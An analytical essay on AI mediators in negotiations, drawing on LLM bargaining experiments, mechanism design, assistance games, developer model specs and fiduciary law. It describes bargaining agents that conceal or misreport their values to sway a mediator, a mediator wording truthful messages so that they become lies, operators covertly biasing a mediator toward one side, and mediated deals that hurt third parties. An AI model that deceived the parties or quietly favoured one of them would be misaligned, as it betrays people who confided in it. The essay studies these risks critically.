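Researchers can have AI agents bargain thousands of times under controlled conditions, knowing each side's price limit exactly. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations among five leading models without a mediator. Each buyer and seller had a secret price limit and could send messages freely, but only formal offers were binding.

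The model that got the largest share of the gains and the most deals opened far from its limit and then conceded in measured steps. Models that conceded quickly did badly on both measures as buyers. At least against these opponents, an agent gained by concealing its limit, so its owner would have little reason to make it more candid. Some models accepted deals that lost them money, which the theory of voluntary trade assumes nobody will do.

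Bergemann and colleagues also trained two smaller models to bargain. Training on examples of negotiations roughly doubled the models' share of the gains, but they closed fewer deals. The models were then trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and gets a numerical reward for the results. This brought the deal rate back up, but the models lost some of the extra gains. The reward did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a bad deal. A developer who trained a mediator with a similar reward would risk making it push for agreement even when the deal is not worth making.

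Erdogan and colleagues varied what the bargainers knew about each other. They tested ten models in three settings: exchanges of several resources, haggling over one object, and small auctions with three buyers and three sellers. With the least disclosure, an agent knew only its own values. With coarse disclosure, it also got a rough indication, such as which resource the other side preferred or whether a profitable deal existed. With full disclosure, it saw everyone's exact values.

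More information helped some models and hurt others. In the table, the bargaining score is 1 for a deal that splits the gains equally and 0 for no deal. The other figures are shares of the largest possible total gain.

| Setting | Model | Coarse information | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource exchange | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Resource exchange | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
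| Resource exchange | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Bargaining, six messages | GPT-6 Sol | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Bargaining, six messages | Grok 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| Auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

Full information made GPT-6 Sol's bargains more balanced but reduced the total gains from its exchanges. It raised Grok 4.7's agreement rate from 80 to 100 per cent, but the split became very uneven. As a seller, Grok 4.7 kept almost 99 per cent of the gains when it spoke first and only 17 per cent when it spoke second. In the auctions, full information led sellers to ask for more and most buyers to offer less, so profitable trades failed.

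One of the resource markets shows how exact figures can reduce the total gain. Agent A has two units of X to trade, which it values at 5 each, and wants Y, which it values at 95 per unit. Agent B has two units of Y, which it values at 45 each, and wants X, which it values at 55 per unit. If they swap two units for two, A gains 180 and B gains 20, for a total of 200. But B could demand both units of X for one unit of Y. A might accept because it would still gain 85. B would gain 65, and the total would fall to 150.

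B can tell how much A would give up if it sees A's exact values, but not if it knows only that A prefers Y. In markets where the second agent had more room to make such demands, full information raised GPT-6 Sol's average from 0.63 to 1.50 such counteroffers per negotiation. The second agent's gains rose by 11 per cent of the maximum total, while the first agent's fell by 22.5 per cent.

Exact figures are more useful when the possible trades are more complicated. When there were ten resources instead of two, full information produced higher total gains than coarse information for nine of the ten models and made almost no difference for GPT-6 Sol.

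Erdogan and colleagues found that mediation worked best with full information and direct bargaining with coarse information, a pattern that held for all four models they tried. The mediator, a third copy of the same model the two agents used, proposed a trade that each side privately accepted or rejected. With less than full information, the mediator did worse than direct bargaining, because agents who talked to each other could learn what they were missing.

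This supports giving exact figures to a mediator and only rough ones to the bargainers. But the mediator and the bargainers had different goals as well as different information. The mediator tried to maximize the total gain, while each bargainer tried to maximize its own. The researchers also gave the mediator the true values, so the agents had no opportunity to lie.

In the market above, B would have a strong reason to misreport its values. A mediator that maximizes the total proposes two units for two, which gives B only 20. Suppose B reports that it values X at 40 and Y at 60. An even swap would then appear to leave B worse off, so the best trade the mediator can propose is two units of X for one unit of Y. A accepts because it gains 85. B's true gain rises from 20 to 65, and the total falls to 150, the same outcome as when B bargained directly and knew A's exact values.

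## What would it mean for one AI to be loyal to both sides?

Agent B's lie led to the trade that a mediator with a different but equally defensible aim would have proposed if both agents had reported honestly. A mediator that maximizes the total gain proposes two units of X for two of Y, which gives A 180 and B 20. One that maximizes the Nash product, the two gains multiplied together, proposes two units of X for one of Y. That trade gives A 85 and B 65, for a product of 5,525, compared with 3,600 for the first trade. Someone has to choose between aims like these before an AI can serve both sides.

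### What should the mediator maximize?

When the mediator knows both valuations, the sum of the two sides' gains doesn't determine the price of a sale. If a seller values an item at 0.4 and a buyer values it at 0.9, their gains add up to 0.5 at any price in between, while the product of their gains (the Nash product) is largest at 0.65. But the mediator has to choose its rule before the two sides report their valuations, and the rule affects which sales go through.

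Suppose everyone in the running example knows that the seller's cost is 0, and only the buyer's valuation is private. At a posted price p, the buyer accepts with probability 1 − p. The seller's expected profit is p(1 − p), and the buyer's expected surplus before he learns his valuation is (1 − p)²/2.

| Aim | Price | Chance of a sale | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
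| Largest sum | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Largest Nash product | 0.25 | 75% | 0.188 | 0.281 | 0.469 |
| Most for the seller | 0.50 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.375 |

To get the largest sum, the seller has to give the object away, since any positive price loses some sales.

Myerson and Bengt Holmström proposed a more modest test in 1983. They call a rule incentive efficient if no other rule that keeps both sides honest and willing to take part would benefit some type of either party without hurting any other type. A price of 0.6 fails, because cutting it to 0.5 raises the seller's average gain from 0.24 to 0.25 and hurts no buyer. Every price from 0 to 0.5 passes, so the test excludes bad rules but doesn't choose among the rest.

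The mediator should also use its aim to choose the rule, not to settle each pair of reports. If it calculated the Nash solution from the reports, it would charge the buyer half of whatever value he claimed. He would claim 0 and pay nothing, so the product of the gains would be zero.

When both valuations are private, buyers with different valuations can prefer different rules. A buyer with valuation v who can make the seller a single offer expects a gain of v²/4, the same as from a midpoint mediator that can read both valuations. So here too, only buyers with valuations below about 0.85 prefer making the offer to the rule that maximizes the two sides' expected total gain. Both rules are incentive efficient, but a buyer who argues for either one reveals something about his valuation, which is a good reason to fix the rule before the parties arrive.

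I think the best argument for seeking the largest total gain for both sides is that people would choose it if they didn't yet know whether they would be buying or selling, provided they cared only about their average gain in money. The argument is weaker for parents dividing up school holidays, who have no common unit in which to add their gains. The Nash product needs no common unit, but calculating it requires honest information about what each side would get by walking away.

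Yang and colleagues write the general problem as maximizing a weighted sum of the users' utilities, within rules about authority and access to information. Someone outside the system has to choose the weights. In their benchmark, Yang and colleagues fix the weights in advance, for example by letting the higher-ranking user win or by counting everyone equally, and they leave more general ways of combining preferences to later work. Opponents in a negotiation are unlikely to agree on the weights. In the table above, choosing the Nash product amounts to giving the buyer's gain two thirds the weight of the seller's.

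### Robots that learn from people who disagree

AI researchers had the same difficulty teaching robots what people want. In an assistance game, a robot tries to maximize a person's payoff, which it doesn't know at first and learns by watching the person act. If the robot serves only one person, that person has no reason to mislead it. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that serves several people. The robot maximizes a combination of their payoffs, such as the sum or the payoff of whoever does worst, but each person still wants only the best result for themselves and so may have a reason to mislead it.

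Suppose a household robot works ten hours a day and divides its time between cooking and cleaning by averaging what two people demonstrate. One wants two hours of cooking and the other wants six. If both demonstrate what they want, the robot cooks for four hours. The second person can get her six hours by demonstrating ten, because the average of two and ten is six. Once the first person notices, he demonstrates zero. The robot then cooks for five hours and has learned only that one person wants less than five hours and the other wants more.

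Fickinger and colleagues tested this kind of manipulation in a small simulated world, where the robot inferred a single set of goals from two people's pooled demonstrations. The second person did best by demonstrating honestly if the two shared some goals, but did better by demonstrating a misleading route if they shared none.

They also applied a voting theorem by Allan Gibbard to cases where people care little about the demonstrations compared with what the robot does afterwards. In those cases, a rule that doesn't use chance and gives everyone a best strategy regardless of what the others do must either allow only two outcomes or make one person a dictator. A posted price allows only two outcomes, since the object either sells at that price or doesn't.

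A second paper by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), showed that a computer can quickly work out the best exaggeration, so the difficulty of the calculation is no protection against it. Their real-world example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in 2016. Pranksters taught it to make racist remarks in less than a day.

Their remedy is to learn from actions that matter to the people who take them. Suppose the woman who wants six hours of cooking demonstrates ten and has to live with them that day, and her loss grows steadily with the distance from six. Each extra hour she demonstrates changes the robot's later cooking time by only half an hour. She therefore stops benefiting from exaggeration if a demonstration day matters to her more than half as much as the robot's later work. In a vote by three people on three options, giving the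 act of voting as much weight as the result cuts the share of possible preferences open to manipulation from 1/3 to 1/9.

This remedy doesn't help much in mediation, because what a buyer tells the mediator usually affects him only through the deal. His past purchases are better evidence because he made them for his own use, as long as he didn't expect a mediator to see them.

Later work applies the same ideas to the people whose judgements train language models. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls a training method strategyproof if no rater can expect to get a model they prefer by misreporting, whatever the other raters submit. A weaker version lets a rater gain up to ε by misreporting. By this measure, ε for the midpoint mediator is 0.5, because a buyer whose true value is 1 and who knows that the seller reported 0 can cut the price from 0.5 to 0 by reporting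 0 too. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes other attempts to get groups in conflict to report their preferences truthfully, and treats this as partly a mechanism design problem.

### Keeping a secret without lying

A mediator can withhold information or make random proposals without deceiving anyone. When a peace mediator proposes equal shares because of a random draw, it makes no claim about the opponent's strength, and both states know the odds. The auction-house employee, however, lied by telling a buyer that the seller wanted $3,600 when she had asked for $3,200.

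A language model can turn a truthful message into a lie through its choice of words. Under the best rule without a subsidy, a seller who would accept as little as 0.5 and a buyer who would pay up to 0.7 get no deal. The mediator can truthfully tell them that the rule produces no sale. Telling them that no price would suit them both would be a lie, but a model trying to give a helpful explanation could easily write that. Likewise, "I propose 0.6" can be truthful when "0.6 is the most he'll pay" is a lie. For a simple sale, the developer could avoid this risk by writing the few permitted messages in advance.

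Direct questions are harder to handle. Suppose the mediator has posted a price of 0.6, and the seller asks whether the buyer would pay more. If the buyer would pay 0.9, answering "yes" reveals what he told the mediator in confidence, while "no" is a lie. The mediator can decline to answer, but this protects the buyer only if it would decline whatever his limit was. If it answers "no" whenever a buyer won't pay more, the seller will understand every refusal as a "yes". So the mediator should announce at the outset that it never answers such questions, and keep to this even when the truthful answer would help close the deal.

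Refusing doesn't help when the seller asks, "Should I accept?" An adviser who worked only for her and knew what the mediator knows might tell her to hold out for more. The mediator can remind her that 0.6 is above the minimum she reported, but it would mislead her if it let her think this was an adviser's recommendation. She needs to get that recommendation from someone else, perhaps a delegate of her own, and the mediator should tell her so before she confides in it.

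### What developers have published

Anthropic's announcement of a constitution for Claude lists three kinds of principal that the model serves: Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users. A buyer and a seller who share a mediator are both end users, so these categories alone don't distinguish between them.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions from OpenAI above those from an application's developer, and the developer's above those from users. If two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one wins. This rule makes sense when one person changes their mind. But if a mediation product put both sides' messages into one conversation, a literal reading of the rule would let the buyer cancel the seller's request for secrecy by contradicting it later.

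The developer can prevent this by putting the confidentiality rule in its own instructions, which neither user can override. That helps the mediator keep its promise of confidentiality to each side when the other presses it for information, but the developer can still change the rule.

OpenAI has since revised the document, and the current version dates from 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explained that models need to understand human intentions and values as well as specific instructions. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists the five as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged. He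 also notes several new pages on using context, including a warning against giving away private information.

The five values don't by themselves resolve a conflict between two users. The seller wants a high price and the buyer a low one, so the model can't be fully faithful to both. OpenAI describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The seller would understand her position better if she knew the buyer's limit.

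Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's reliance on rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Claude's constitution. A party deciding whether to reveal its limit may prefer a rule, because it can predict what the mediator will do with that information. Good character is more useful when the dispute raises an issue the rule's author did not consider.

### Mediators, dual agents and fiduciaries

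Human mediators also keep secrets for both sides. The Model Standards of Conduct for mediators, which three American professional bodies adopted in 2005, forbid them to pass on anything from a private session, "directly or indirectly", without consent. A strict reading would rule out a price calculated from the buyer's and seller's limits, since the seller can work back from the price to the buyer's limit. An AI mediator that sets prices this way should first get both sides' consent to having their limits inferred.

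Many American states also keep what people say in mediation out of court. But the Uniform Mediation Act, a model law that about a dozen states have adopted, defines a mediator as an individual, so the parties to a session run entirely by software may lack the Act's protection. They could sign their own confidentiality agreement, but that may not keep the records from a court.

Estate agents sometimes represent both sides of a sale, which lawyers call dual agency. California allows this if both sides consent, but the agent needs each side's permission before telling the other what price that side would really accept. Florida forbids dual agency but lets an agent act as a "transaction broker", who must deal honestly with both sides without owing either undivided loyalty. That term describes an AI mediator more accurately than "your agent", because a mediator can't bargain hard for two opponents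 at once.

Yang and Nyarko use a different model, the information fiduciary, which they trace to the law professor Jack Balkin. Each side can give this intermediary sensitive information, and legal or technical constraints prevent anyone from using or disclosing it in a way that harms that side.

The ban on detrimental use is hard to apply to a price. Suppose the seller reports 0.3. Under the best rule without a subsidy, a buyer who truthfully reports 0.9 pays 0.567, but he would have paid 0.467 if he had reported 0.6, so honesty costs him 0.1 in this sale. But averaged over all the sellers he might have met, he does better by being honest. One could therefore read the duty as requiring incentive compatibility, meaning that the mediator may use what a party reveals if telling the truth is in that party's interest on average. If the duty had to hold whatever the other side reported, the mediator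 could use only posted prices and lotteries over them.

Lina Khan and David Pozen argue that a company can't be loyal to its users and its shareholders at the same time, and that calling it a fiduciary may do little except delay stronger regulation. Andrew Tuch replies that fiduciary law routinely covers people with duties to several principals, and that the objection confuses what a company owes with what its managers owe. Yang and Nyarko, who summarize this debate, think the objection has less force for a mediator that serves two people in one transaction and doesn't make money from their information. Their experiment fits that description well, but a commercial platform that charges commission or wants to train its next model on the interviews may not.

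### The operator's own interests

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists the developer, the deploying organization, the operator and the end user as principals whose interests may conflict, and treats deciding whose interests come first as a matter of governance as well as engineering. A mediator's operator has particular power because the parties may not see its instructions to the model. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 Model Spec that users may be unaware of developer messages. An operator could tell the model to favour sellers whenever several prices are acceptable, and both sides would see only a plausible proposal.

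OpenAI gave developers broad freedom partly because it expected those who restrict their users too much to lose customers to competitors. Competition protects people less when only one side chooses the mediator. A retailer might pay a mediation company to handle thousands of complaints a year, while each shopper uses the service once. The mediation company could then lose the retailer's business by proposing generous refunds, but would lose almost nothing if a shopper felt cheated.

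The sides could reduce this risk by choosing the mediator jointly and paying equal flat fees, due whether or not they reach a deal. The operator could also publish the mediator's full instructions. OpenAI said it published its own rules partly because people need to understand how and why AI treats them as it does, and the same reason applies here. The instructions wouldn't reveal a bias that the model learned in training, so the sides would still have to test for that.

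### When should secrecy end?

Some secrets can make the mediator an accomplice. Suppose a seller tells it that she has wound back her car's mileage counter. If the mediator then proposes a price based on the false mileage, it helps her defraud the buyer. A party might also reveal a plan to hurt someone. The Uniform Mediation Act doesn't protect threats of violence or statements by people who use mediation to plan or conceal a crime. These exceptions allow the statements into court as evidence but don't by themselves oblige the mediator to report anyone.

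Such a narrow exception needn't make people less honest about price. A buyer can safely report that he would pay 0.9, because the figure isn't evidence of a crime. People hiding a fraud will learn not to mention it, so the exception will catch few of them.

A broad exception does more damage because a model that could disclose whatever it thought unfair to conceal would sometimes disclose an ordinary price limit. In the earlier example of a leaky mediator, a buyer at 0.9 gained 0.2q by lying if his answer leaked with probability q. If the model wrongly invoked the exception in 5 per cent of cases, he would gain 0.01 by lying, or $100 if 1 stands for $10,000.

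The mediator could instead withdraw from a suspicious case without giving a reason. How much this reveals depends on how often it withdraws from innocent ones. If 2 per cent of cases involve fraud and the mediator withdraws from all of those and no others, withdrawing reveals the fraud. If it also withdraws from 10 per cent of honest cases, perhaps because they are too complicated, the chance that a withdrawal means fraud is only about 17 per cent. This protects honest parties from suspicion but gives a defrauded buyer only a weak warning. When someone's life is in danger, a weak warning isn't enough, and the parties should know before they start that the mediator will alert a person who can act.

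### Deals at other people's expense

A mediator can satisfy both parties and still harm others. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that a system may be transparent and perform almost perfectly, yet remain misaligned because it serves one group at the expense of others.

Suppose a company earns 100 a year from a patented drug, and a rival challenges the patent. If the rival wins and enters the market, competition lowers the price and each company earns 30. If they settle and the rival stays out in return for half the profits, each earns 50. The sum of gains and the Nash product both favour the settlement. The extra 40 that the companies earn between them comes from the higher prices that patients and insurers pay, but neither formula counts those losses.

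RealPage, whose rent-setting software pooled competing landlords' data, shows how this can happen among competitors. Dai and Merotto note that similar services have appeared for petrol and hotel rooms.

Their profit formula shows that when sharing information about demand makes the firms better off, the gain can come entirely from their customers. Take two firms with a common cost of 1, common demand of 1, an average demand shock of zero and r = 1/4. The average price is 2 whatever the mediator tells them, because each firm follows a recommendation only if it is that firm's best price given what it knows. The average number of units sold and the average cost of supplying them don't change either. But prices now follow demand more closely, so customers pay more when many of them want to buy, and this extra spending accounts for all the firms' extra profit.

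Real landlords compete in the same market year after year, so the harm could be greater. Dai and Merotto cite research on intermediaries that set prices themselves or help punish firms that undercut the others, but their own model leaves out both practices. They find that sharing information becomes harder to sustain when fewer firms can use the mediator.

The US Department of Justice sued RealPage in August 2024. In November 2025 the department proposed a settlement that would bar RealPage's software from using competitors' current confidential data to recommend rents. RealPage could still train its models on such data once it was at least 12 months old. The delay protects tenants by making the software less useful to landlords, since year-old figures are a poor guide to what a rival will charge this month.

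In Yang and colleagues' formula, a restriction like this limits which actions the mediator may take, whatever weights it gives its users. Adding the tenants as a third party with their own weight would require someone to report their interests and decide how much they count. A ban on sharing current data avoids both steps, but it works only if the landlords and the operator can't agree to waive it.
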